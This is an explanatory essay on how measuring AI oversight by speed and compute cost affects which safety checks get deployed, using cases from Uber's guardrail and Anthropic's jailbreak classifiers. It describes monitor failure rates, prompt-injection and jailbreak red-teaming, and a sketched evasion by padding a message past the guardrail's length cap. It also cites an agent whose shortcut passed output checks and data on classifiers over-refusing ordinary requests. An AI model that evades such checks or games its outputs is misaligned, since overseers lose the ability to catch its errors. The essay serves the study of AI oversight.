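# How measuring oversight as lost speed affects which AI safety mechanisms are adopted

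## What an overhead figure measures and what it leaves out

AI oversight means that a person or program checks what an AI system produces or does, and can stop it, change it or report it. Oversight mechanisms include having a person read a request and click "allow", and having a program scan commands for dangerous ones. Both add overhead in the form of waiting time, computing power or a person's attention. Developers can measure this overhead easily, and they often report it as a percentage slowdown or a delay in milliseconds. The benefit is harder to measure because it consists of accidents that did not happen. Developers who compare mechanisms by overhead may therefore choose the ones with the least overhead, and those may protect less, though neither claim is obviously true.

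The worry is greatest for AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling outside software or sending messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how an agent works in a repeating loop. A language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool, and the outcome goes back to the model. An agent may therefore delete a file by mistake before anyone sees the error, whereas a person has to act on a chatbot's mistake before it can have that kind of effect.

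### Before, alongside or after

A check that runs before an action delays it. The check may be an approval prompt, which pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses the action, or a guardrail, a program that inspects inputs, outputs or actions while the agent runs and can block them. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* describes how approval works. The software records a request for approval instead of running the tool, then resumes the same run once the person answers, which may be much later.

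A check can also run in parallel with the agent. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, documentation for the same toolkit, this is the default for checks on a user's input because it minimises delay. But the agent may already have run tools by the time the check detects a problem. Developers who prefer "safety and cost over latency" can switch to a blocking mode, in which the agent waits for the check to finish.

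A check that runs after an action examines the result or the log. It barely slows the action but cannot prevent it, so its value depends on whether someone can undo the damage. A deleted test file can be restored from a backup, but a bank transfer may be impossible to reverse. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, though the estimate relies on Claude's judgment of each action. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists reversibility, along with the stakes and the agent's tools and memory, among the factors that determine how much checking an agent needs.

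The point at which a check happens also limits what the checker can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. Checks on finished output can miss errors too. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a biology laboratory that was testing agents on fruit-fly data. One agent was supposed to average each fly's movement and then average across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all, and the output passed because the numbers happened to fall within tolerance. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

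### The vocabulary of cost and protection

Latency is the delay that a check adds to one request or action. Delays vary, so engineers often quote the P90, the delay that 90% of requests stay under. Some teams set a maximum in advance, called a latency budget, and deploy only checks that stay within it. Throughput is the amount of work finished per unit of time, such as requests per second or merged code changes per week. Overhead is all the time, computing and human effort that a check adds.

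Measuring protection requires figures other than overhead. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Both rates can drift when people do the checking, partly because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers repeated prompts. Browser warnings had a similar effect years before AI agents existed.

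### The arithmetic

Suppose an action takes *t* seconds, and a check of *c* seconds falls on a fraction *q* of actions. If the agent sits idle during the check, the average action now takes *t* + *qc* seconds, and the share of throughput lost is

*qc* / (*t* + *qc*).

*StepGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that runs 4.22 checks per task. At 599.9 milliseconds each, the checks take up 7.24% of total task time. Some developers instead divide by *t*, the time without checks, which gives a larger percentage for the same check. For example, if checks make a job take 30% longer, this method gives an overhead of 30%, while throughput falls by 23%.

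The value of the check, per action, is

*p* × *d* × *L*,

where *p* is the rate of dangerous actions, *d* is the share of them that the check catches (one minus the miss rate), and *L* is the loss from each one that gets through. None of these three appears in the throughput formula. A program that paused for a tenth of a second and then allowed everything would have the same overhead as a good classifier that took a tenth of a second to decide.

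An invented example shows how far the two quantities can diverge. An agent performs 1,000 actions of ten seconds each. Two are dangerous and would cost $5,000 each. Check A is an automated filter that takes 0.1 seconds on every action and catches 20% of the dangerous ones. Check B sends 15% of actions to a reviewer who earns $120 an hour, spends 20 seconds on each, and catches 80% of all dangerous actions.

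| | Check A | Check B, alert reviewer | Check B, tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time added | 100 seconds | 3,000 seconds | 3,000 seconds |
| Throughput lost | about 1% | about 23% | about 23% |
| Dangerous actions caught | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Average loss prevented | $2,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| Reviewer's wages | none | $100 | $100 |

A has much higher throughput, but B is much better financially as long as the reviewer is alert. Delay also costs money, and B delays the agent 48 minutes longer than A does. An hour of the agent's time would have to be worth more than about $7,300 for that extra delay to cancel B's advantage.

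If the reviewer tires and catches only 10% of dangerous actions, A prevents twice as much damage as B and costs almost nothing. B's reviewer would need to catch about 21% for B to match A after wages. Low stakes also favour A. If each dangerous action cost $50 instead of $5,000, even an alert reviewer would prevent only $80 of damage for $100 in wages.

B's protection depends as much on which actions are selected for review as on how carefully the reviewer reads them. The reviewer sees only 150 of the 1,000 actions. If these were chosen at random, they would include only 15% of the dangerous actions on average, so even a careful reviewer could not achieve the 80% catch rate. The table also assumes that a tired reviewer still takes 20 seconds per action. If the reviewer clicks through each one in two seconds, the throughput loss falls from 23% to about 3%, and a team that tracked only throughput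 would mistake the failure of its check for an improvement.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm of leaving it unreviewed. If errors do not spread from one action to the next, the cheapest policy is to review everything when harm exceeds cost and nothing otherwise. If errors do spread, partial review can be best. For an agent whose harm per action is a third of the review cost, it is best to review about a fifth of actions. In the invented example, an unreviewed action has an expected harm of $10 and a review costs 67 cents. Harm exceeds cost, so by the first rule the reviewer should read all 1,000 actions, which would take more than five and a half hours.

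A reviewer who is sent too many actions may stop checking them carefully. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. The test set held 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the fewest dangerous actions got through (22%) when the guard sent 72% of all actions to the reviewer. Sending every action raised that to 39%. Turan built the fatigue into the model and tested no human reviewers, so the study shows what follows if people tire in this way but gives no evidence of how fast they do.

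### The unchecked agent as the baseline

An overhead figure usually compares an agent running with a check to the same agent running without it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that act in physical settings. Its latency ratio divides the average running time of the guarded agent by that of the unguarded one, so 1.0 means no overhead. Even a flawless guardrail that took no time would score 1.0, the same as having no guardrail, so the ratio alone can never show that a check is better than no check. The paper also reports attack success and false blocks, which lets readers see what the added time achieved.

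The same thing happens with tests of completed work. *SkillGuard* (2026) reports that agents completed 87.1% of harmless tasks without its permission system and 80.6% with it. Measuring this is sensible because false blocks stop useful work, but a test made up only of harmless tasks can't show what harm the system prevents. Throughput is an even odder measure because it counts harmful actions as finished work. In the invented example, a check that stops the agent's two dangerous actions lowers output by two units.

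Cost models can have this bias built in. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) assigns a higher cost to a decision sent to a human than to one the agent makes alone. If those were the only costs, the total would always be lowest with no human review. The paper also adds a penalty for the agent's unsupervised errors, and human review can lower the total cost only when that penalty is included.

*AgentGuard* (2026) reports safety effects alongside overhead, comparing a guarded coding agent with an unguarded one across 300 runs. Reviewers found 129 safety gains, where the guard prevented an abnormal action, and 32 adverse effects, including seven where the guard introduced abnormal behaviour itself. Some harmless work went undone in 55 runs. Another option is to fix the level of safety and measure the effort needed to reach it, which a good check reduces. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites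 a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Safeguards that work by causing delay fare worst when compared with a system with no oversight. Reid and colleagues recommend a limit on each reviewer's workload. When the workload exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Slowing down preserves the reviewer's attention, but all of the delay counts as overhead.

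### Neglected protection or justified economy

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these habits of measurement reflect the field's priorities. Agent development, they write, "largely measures success through task outcomes such as speed, accuracy, and throughput", while treating human oversight as separate from the quality of the system. They expect this neglect to reinforce itself. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve quickly, training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review even less likely. To restore some friction, they propose that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, that employers plant known errors to test whether anyone catches them, and that nobody doing oversight have a productivity target that discourages scrutiny.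 They reject the objection that better tools will solve the problem, arguing that better explanations still need an attentive reader and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for its premise is thin. The paper's sentence about speed and throughput cites *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), a year-long study of 42 professionals in cancer radiotherapy, where the phrase is a background remark about research on AI at work. The study's own findings illustrate the danger, since treatment planning became 15% faster with an AI tool while one specialist admitted to approving its plans too quickly, but they don't show how developers of agents choose their checks. Passi and Singh add that market incentives often reward seamless completion over work that people can inspect. However, Samir Passi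 co-authored all three works, so they are not independent sources. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) provide separate support in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, where they write that engineering budgets, not risk, now determine what companies monitor, but this is an opinion article and offers no survey to back the claim.

On the opposing reading, delay is a real drawback and may add little safety. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that oversight can impose significant costs and undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work alone. Partnership on AI warns that automated monitoring can add costs comparable to those of running the agent. Anthropic argues that rules requiring a human to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, written by Gomes and McPeak for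 the coding-tool company Cursor, goes further and calls frequent prompts a safety problem, because people stop reading them carefully. Both companies sell agents that are more attractive with fewer interruptions, which is a reason to ask for their data, though the calculation for a tired reviewer shows that they could easily be right.

Nobody in this dispute defends a human check on every action. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review everything, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls approval of each action impossible once chains of actions grow long. The dispute is about what happens when a team reduces its checks. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, teams that cut overhead will often have accepted a higher miss rate, or never measured it. If the companies are right, the lighter check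 will catch about as much as the slow one, or more, because the slow one caught so little.

Telling these apart requires the miss rates before and after the change, and some record of why the team made it. Approval rates are a poor substitute because they can be high even when review is careful. A flawless reviewer of the 150 actions in the invented example would approve at least 148 of them, or about 99%. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of manual prompts, which may reflect inattention, but the rate alone doesn't show that.

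## Agent guardrails and Uber's 100-millisecond limit

Researchers who build guardrails could supply the figures this dispute lacks, since they can measure how long a check takes and how much danger it stops, but most publish only some of these figures. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) sorted 92 papers on defending AI agents by how they reported benefits and overhead. Only 18 (19.6%) covered attacks stopped, useful work preserved, delay, and tokens used (the words and word fragments that language models read and write). Another 23 focused on security and useful work and gave delay less attention. Fifteen focused on security and computing overhead, and the other 36 discussed overhead only in general terms.

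Only about a third of the papers made delay or compute use a main measure, which doesn't fit the simplest worry about overhead, that researchers judge guardrails mainly by speed. The more common problem is that a company with a latency limit can't tell from the literature which guardrails would meet it, or how much protection it would give up by choosing the fastest.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, found even less reporting on agents that do security work, such as hunting for software vulnerabilities. Of 100 peer-reviewed papers, 32 measured what the agent cost to run, but only three measured what its safety mechanisms added. Nie and colleagues call such measurements necessary because safety constraints are "unlikely to be adopted" if their delay or cost is prohibitive. That is nearly true by definition, since "prohibitive" means too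 high to accept. How much delay companies actually refuse remains an open question, and the review gives no example of a company rejecting a safeguard for being too slow.

### Delays measured on different scales

Even the published delays are hard to compare. The 7.24% overhead in *StepGuard* comes from tasks that lasted about 35 seconds on average, including 2.53 seconds of checks. If an agent needed only five seconds for the task itself and triggered the same number of checks, they would take up about a third of the total time.

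Delay per check can mislead too, because the number of checks per task varies. In the same tests, another guardrail, ShieldAgent-THU, took 896.3 milliseconds per check, about 49% longer than StepGuard. It also ran 5.86 checks per task against StepGuard's 4.22, so it added more than twice as much time to each task.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 25 milliseconds per check. Its guardrail uses a language model to turn the instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. A small network then updates a running summary of the task and estimates the risk of going ahead. DreamGuard is fast partly because it writes no text, whereas StepGuard generates about 196 tokens per check. Lin and colleagues timed each check from the arrival of the input to the decision, on a single Nvidia H100 processor. They don't report the share of task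 time that checks take, so their result can't be compared with StepGuard's 7.24%.

AdvGuard, which Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, takes an average of 32.96 milliseconds. It looks for users who try to extract an application's hidden instructions, sometimes through a series of innocent-looking questions. It checks each user message but not the agent's later actions. If one message sets off twenty tool calls, AdvGuard delays the work once, while a guardrail that checks every action delays it twenty times. AdvGuard therefore adds little delay partly because it checks less and partly because its design is efficient.

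For agents in physical settings, Wang and colleagues timed each household task from start to finish in a simulator. Their latency ratio depends on the speed of the agent as well as the guardrail, so the same check appears to add less overhead when the agent is slower. They found that checks based only on fixed rules added almost no delay, while those that consult a large language model added the most.

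| Guardrail or study | Published cost | What one measurement covers | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *StepGuard* | 599.9 ms, or 7.24% | One tool call, or one task | Total task time, including checks |
| DreamGuard, by Lin and colleagues | 25 ms | One proposed action | No baseline |
| AdvGuard, by Nayan and colleagues | 32.96 ms | One user message | No baseline |
| Embodied agents, by Wang and colleagues | A latency ratio | One household task | The same agent without a guardrail |

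The range widens further when other kinds of defence are included. Shahriar and colleagues list one that varies the wording of prompts to make attacks harder, which takes about 0.06 milliseconds, and another that investigates suspected intrusions from logs, which takes about 30 minutes, or 30 million times as long. They warn against ranking the systems in their table, because each ran on its own task, workload and hardware.

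### Do slower guardrails catch more?

Running several guardrails on the same tasks gives a fairer comparison. Lin and colleagues did this with AgentDojo, a set of tool-using tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. A dangerous run counts as caught if the guardrail intervened at any step.

| Guardrail | Time per check | Dangerous runs caught | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
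| DreamGuard | 0.034 s | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| TRACES | 0.106 s | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| PolicyGuard | 0.128 s | 36.8% | 24.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.446 s | 67.4% | 6.3% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 1.182 s | 76.6% | 19.6% |
| GuardAgent | 7.029 s | 57.8% | 30.6% |
| SafePred | 8.012 s | 33.5% | 5.1% |

A guardrail's speed did not reliably predict how many dangerous runs it caught. DreamGuard, the fastest, caught the largest share, and the slowest guardrail caught the smallest. But DreamGuard also stopped 29.4% of harmless runs, which would make it hard to use, and AgentDoG caught almost as many dangerous runs with a third fewer false alarms. Among the four rivals that took less than two seconds, the slower ones caught more. That pattern did not hold on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where PolicyGuard caught 54.4% in 0.088 seconds and AgentDoG caught 25.3% in 1.122 seconds.

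The ranking should be read with some caution because Lin and colleagues built the winning system and adapted the others to their test. Their trial with a live agent was also small. DreamGuard intervened in 35 of 48 unsafe cases, only three more than TS-Guard, and both preserved the same amount of useful work.

Other teams also found that heavier checks are not always stronger. In the *StepGuard* tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time without a guardrail, 18.1% with ShieldAgent-THU and 1.2% with the faster StepGuard. Wang and colleagues found that some guardrails protected less well when given the robot's camera image as well as the text. When one of them, EMBGuard, checked instructions before planning began, adding the image raised the share of attacks that got past it from 33.07% to 64.07%.

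These guardrails differ in training and design as well as speed, though, so the results don't show what happens when a developer makes one guardrail faster. The developer might speed it up by shortening its reasoning, using a smaller model or checking fewer actions, and any of these could raise its miss rate. Two-stage checking, which Anthropic uses in its jailbreak classifiers, is meant to limit that increase by sending only suspicious cases to a slower model.

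The comparison also suggests why engineers find delay an attractive measure. GuardAgent took 5.3 to 7.0 seconds per check across the four benchmarks Lin and colleagues used, but it caught from 44.3% to 88.9% of dangerous runs. An engineer could predict its delay on a new task fairly well but would have little idea of its miss rate. A limit on delay is therefore much easier to specify and enforce than a limit on missed attacks.

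### How Uber's limit shaped its guardrail

The ride-hailing company Uber set such a limit. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for the company's customer-facing agents. Each agent has a written list of the kinds of request it should handle. The guardrail blocks attacks and can also block harmless requests outside that list, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for medical advice. It checks the user's request before the agent starts and the agent's reply before the user sees it, so both checks make the user wait.

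Uber's engineers decided that the guardrail could use only a small, fixed fraction of an application's response time, so they limited each call to the guardrail's model to under 100 milliseconds at P90. They don't publish the fraction. If they used the 5% ceiling that software-security researchers have applied to memory-protection defences, the limit would imply a response time of about two seconds for the application.

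A budget set this way depends on how long users already wait and does not account for how much harm an error could do. Suppose one agent answers questions about fares and another issues refunds. If both take two seconds, their guardrails get the same time to decide, although a mistake by the refund agent could be far more expensive. If the refund agent became faster, its guardrail would get less time, even though the danger had not changed.

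The limit influenced several parts of the design, starting with the verdict, which is a single token meaning "allow" or "block". A language model reads the whole prompt, then writes its answer one token at a time, so writing a one-token answer takes almost no time. But the model can't write out its reasoning before it decides. Pal and colleagues don't compare it with one that reasons first, so the effect on the miss rate is unknown.

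The pressure to save time also led to an engineering improvement that is unlikely to affect protection. About 93% of the text the model reads is the same instructions and policy every time. The server processes this part once and reuses the result, so each new check mainly involves reading the user's request or the agent's reply.

The engineers also capped the prompt at 4,096 tokens. The system rejects anything longer before it reaches the model, which affects 2.1% of production traffic, or about 500 of the 23,738 prompts in one sample. Pal and colleagues don't explain what happens to these requests afterward. If the system turns them away, some customers lose service for sending long but harmless messages. If it passes them to the agent unchecked, an attacker could evade the guardrail by padding a message.

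The limit also excluded models that run on other companies' servers. Uber's engineers tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and serving delays kept them from consistently responding within 100 milliseconds. The published comparison therefore includes only models that Uber could run itself. It gives no error rates for the hosted models, which might have caught more attacks or fewer.

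The engineers weighed accuracy and ease of operation as well as speed. They rejected the fastest of four approaches, a simpler method that compares each request with stored examples, because it classified requests poorly and needed a constantly updated set of examples for every agent. They also rejected a hybrid that used stored examples for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Its accuracy was good, but it was more complicated to run.

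### The model that Uber chose

Pal and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen family on requests to one representative agent. They used three sets of legitimate requests, so the table gives a range for those.

| Model | Median delay | Legitimate requests approved | Out-of-domain requests approved | Generic attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (deployed) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 5% | 15% |
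| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 0% | 7% |

Uber deployed the model with the highest miss rate for generic attacks. Qwen3-VL-30B let through fewer than half as many, and only a fifth as many out-of-domain requests, but Pal and colleagues say it was passed over because its median delay of 150 milliseconds exceeded the target. Critics of overhead figures fear this pattern, in which a company's limit on delay rules out a stricter check and the company deploys one that misses more.

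But the deployed model also approved the most legitimate requests. On two of the three test sets, Qwen3-VL-30B blocked 4% of them and the deployed model blocked 1%. Uber considered more than speed. It rejected the fastest model because that model blocked between a third and half of legitimate requests, even though it met the limit and let through fewer attacks than the deployed one.

Only the two fastest of the five models passed the 100-millisecond test, and choosing between them was easy because one was unusable. The limit had thus ruled out three models before anyone had to weigh missed attacks against blocked customers.

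The deployed model may also be more lenient, since it approved more requests of nearly every kind, good and bad. Such a classifier can usually be made stricter by requiring more confidence before it allows a request, which lowers the miss rate and raises the false-block rate. A fairer test would adjust both 30B models until they blocked the same share of legitimate requests, then count the attacks that each let through. Pal and colleagues publish no such test, so part of the gap between 15% and 7% could come from how strictly each model was set.

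The deployed model has about 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it was faster than models with 7 or 8 billion because it uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. Pressure to reduce delay can therefore lead engineers to choose either a smaller model or a larger, more efficient one.

### Why the later tests were faster

Uber's limit applies to P90, meaning 90% of calls must finish within 100 milliseconds, but the table of models gives medians. The deployed model's median was 95 milliseconds, so to meet the limit, another 40% of all its calls would have had to take between 95 and 100 milliseconds, which is unlikely. The model probably failed the official test at this stage, and the engineers seem to have compared medians with a P90 limit.

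Later tests show much shorter delays. At 5 to 50 requests per second, the median was 19 to 25 milliseconds and the P90 was 57 to 61 milliseconds. These tests timed only the call to the model, on one processor with the 4,096-token cap, and excluded delays from the network and the rest of the application. Uber had also moved to a new serving system that reused the shared instructions and divided the work differently between machines. Pal and colleagues credit the new design with cutting delays by about 30%. That would reduce a median of 95 milliseconds only to about 67, so differences in what the two tests measured probably explain much of the remaining difference.

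The improvement might have brought the rejected model, Qwen3-VL-30B, within the 100-millisecond limit. In the first comparison, it took about 1.6 times as long as the deployed model. If that ratio held on the new system, its P90 would be between 90 and 96 milliseconds. This estimate is rough because the two models have different designs and may not benefit equally from the changes. Still, Uber may have excluded the stricter model because of a delay that its engineers later learned to remove. Pal and colleagues do not report comparing the models again on the new system.

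### What a 200-millisecond limit would have selected

If Uber had set the limit at 200 milliseconds and still compared medians, all five models would have qualified, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B would have blocked too many legitimate requests. The real choice would have been between the deployed model and Qwen3-VL-30B, and Uber would have needed a criterion other than the limit to make it.

If 1% of 10,000 requests were attacks, Qwen3-VL-30B would stop eight more attacks than the deployed model but block 297 more legitimate requests. These estimates use the error rates for generic attacks and randomly sampled legitimate requests. The extra delay would be 55 milliseconds per request, or about nine minutes in total. Leaving the delay aside, the stricter model would be worthwhile only if a missed attack did more than about 37 times as much harm as a blocked legitimate request.

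For an agent that only answers questions, the deployed model could easily be the better choice, especially since the agent itself may refuse some of the attacks that reach it. For an agent that can move money, a missed attack could do far more harm than 37 failed requests. If attacks made up 10% of requests, the threshold would fall from 37 to about 3.4. The stricter model's main drawback in this example is that it turns away customers, and a limit on delay doesn't measure whether the attacks it stops justify that.

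Another of Uber's experiments suggests that its engineers might well have deployed the same model even with 200 milliseconds available. On PAGE, a benchmark they built from four imaginary agents, they tried adding a list of forbidden requests to the list of permitted ones. The miss rate fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, but the false-block rate rose from 3.6% to 8.2%. They preferred the version without the extra list, which had slightly higher overall accuracy. Both versions were fast enough, so the latency budget doesn't explain their preference for fewer false blocks.

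The PAGE tests also show that protection can improve without a slower model. When the guardrail had only a general description of each agent, it missed 25.0% of the requests it should have blocked. Adding a list of permitted requests cut this to 9.9%, and one round of corrections to the list cut it to 4.7%. The false-block rate barely changed. The same model made all of these decisions, so the gain came from clearer instructions. Most of the added text would be in the part of the prompt that the server can reuse.

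This makes the 15% miss rate in the model comparison a poor estimate of how Uber's guardrail performs today. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of requests and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. Protection is strong if the second figure is a percentage of attacks, but if it is a percentage of all traffic, the guardrail could be missing most attacks, because attacks may make up only a few percent of requests. The team used the first definition on PAGE but doesn't restate it for production.

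The guardrail also checks only the request and the final reply, not the tool calls in between, so it could approve a harmless-looking reply after the agent had already taken a harmful action. Pal and colleagues plan to add checks on tool calls. With the 4.22 calls per task in the *StepGuard* tests, a 100-millisecond limit per check would allow roughly another 0.4 seconds of delay per task. Uber would then have to give the guardrail a larger share of response time, make each check even faster or leave some actions unchecked.

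Uber could use its existing testing process to measure the benefits of a higher limit. Before it enforces a new guardrail policy, it runs the policy in "shadow mode", which applies it to a sample of real traffic without affecting users. Reviewers then examine cases where the new and old policies give different results. The company could test Qwen3-VL-30B the same way, with no added delay for customers, and count the attacks it would have stopped and the legitimate requests it would have blocked.

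## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers: cutting the computing cost

Uber's results don't show whether a company can greatly reduce the resources a check uses without weakening it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to do this with its Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that screen what users ask Claude and what it answers, mainly for help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They back up Claude's training to refuse such requests, because some users get around that training with prompts known as jailbreaks.

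The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic uses language models to generate examples from it, then trains the classifiers on those examples. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous subject. Building a weapon takes many steps, so someone without expertise would need reliable help with most of them.

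### The prototype and the 2025 version

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that used trained copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking it for rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical, and a check that refuses so much will stop many attacks for that reason alone.

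The team then switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added many more examples of harmless content and reset the thresholds for blocking. The paper's best-known figures come from a version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the same work, says the increase was not statistically significant.

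Sharma and colleagues estimated from token prices that the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs. The figure does not measure delay. Their average exchange had about 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. At Anthropic's list prices at the time, Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so the exchange cost about 6.7 cents. Running all of it through Haiku at $0.80 per million input tokens added about 1.6 cents. The paper doesn't report the prototype's overhead, but the same method gives about 89%, since Sonnet-sized classifiers would process every token at Sonnet's input price.

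The refusal rate was lower partly because the task was narrower. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method to cover the prototype's wider range of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. The average also understates the effect on people asking about chemistry. The chemical-weapons version blocked an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry questions and 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science problems.

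It is unclear whether this version was as robust as the prototype. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. After about 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 participants, one found a universal jailbreak. The prototype had withstood a similar amount of effort, but participants in the public test got quicker feedback from an automated grader, which may have made the test easier.

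### What changed in the 2026 redesign

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the 2025 system's overhead and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the classifiers. Pressure to reduce overhead therefore influenced the redesign, but their first change made the system use more compute.

The 2025 design used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, so it could miss harm that was apparent only from the two together. The team replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the answer in the context of the request. It used 50% more computation than the team's rebuilt version of the 2025 design, but testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often. A fixed limit on overhead, like Uber's limit on delay, might have ruled out the exchange classifier.

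The team then reduced the computation with a cascade, in which a lightweight check screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, whose first layer used little computation to discard most of the negative examples. Anthropic also uses a two-stage design to approve its coding agent's actions.

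The check that uses less computing power was at first a language model about a third the size of the stronger classifier, but in the final version it is a linear probe. As Claude processes text, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange appears. It averages scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is less likely to trigger it.

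The probe needs little extra computation because Claude has already computed the activations it uses. For an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. But a probe requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses someone else's model through an ordinary API can't add one.

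| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small model first | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses 96.5% less computation than the rebuilt 2025 design. The cascade produced only part of this saving. Basing the stronger classifier on a newer model and running it more efficiently cut the computation it needs to a third.

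Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1%, down from 23.7%. The percentages have different baselines, since the older figure is a share of the compute used to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer one applies to traffic for Claude Opus 4.0, a more expensive model. Still, if the rebuilt design started with the same 23.7% overhead as the original, a 96.5% saving would reduce it to about 0.8%, so the 1% figure is plausible.

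The claim about refusals is less reliable. Anthropic says refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a small sample, and the second is the share of a month's traffic that the new classifiers flagged. In the paper's own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The refusal rate was slightly higher with the probe than with the small model it replaced.

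### The cost of a cascade

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the expected cost per exchange as

*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first check, *c*₂ is the cost of the second, and *f* is the share of harmless exchanges that go on to the second. They ignore harmful exchanges because these make up so little of ordinary traffic.

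Suppose the stronger classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, and Claude handles 10,000 exchanges. The small model uses a third of a unit per exchange and sends about 10% of exchanges to the stronger classifier. The probe uses almost no compute and sends 5.5%.

| First check | Cost of first check | Exchanges escalated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Small model | 3,333 | 1,000 | 4,333 |
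| Probe | about 0 | 550 | about 550 |

The small model accounts for 77% of the computation in its cascade, so making the stronger classifier more efficient would have saved little. Replacing the small model with the probe cuts the cascade's computation by a factor of 7.9, close to the eightfold reduction that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

A cascade can also work with a first check that uses little compute but raises many false alarms. At the published rates, the system escalates 550 exchanges and refuses only five. If the probe blocked everything it flagged, it would refuse all 550. But the saving depends on *f*. If the probe had to escalate 20% of traffic, perhaps because it covered more subjects, the compute needed would rise from 550 units to 2,000. Escalation also adds some delay, but only to exchanges that need a second check.

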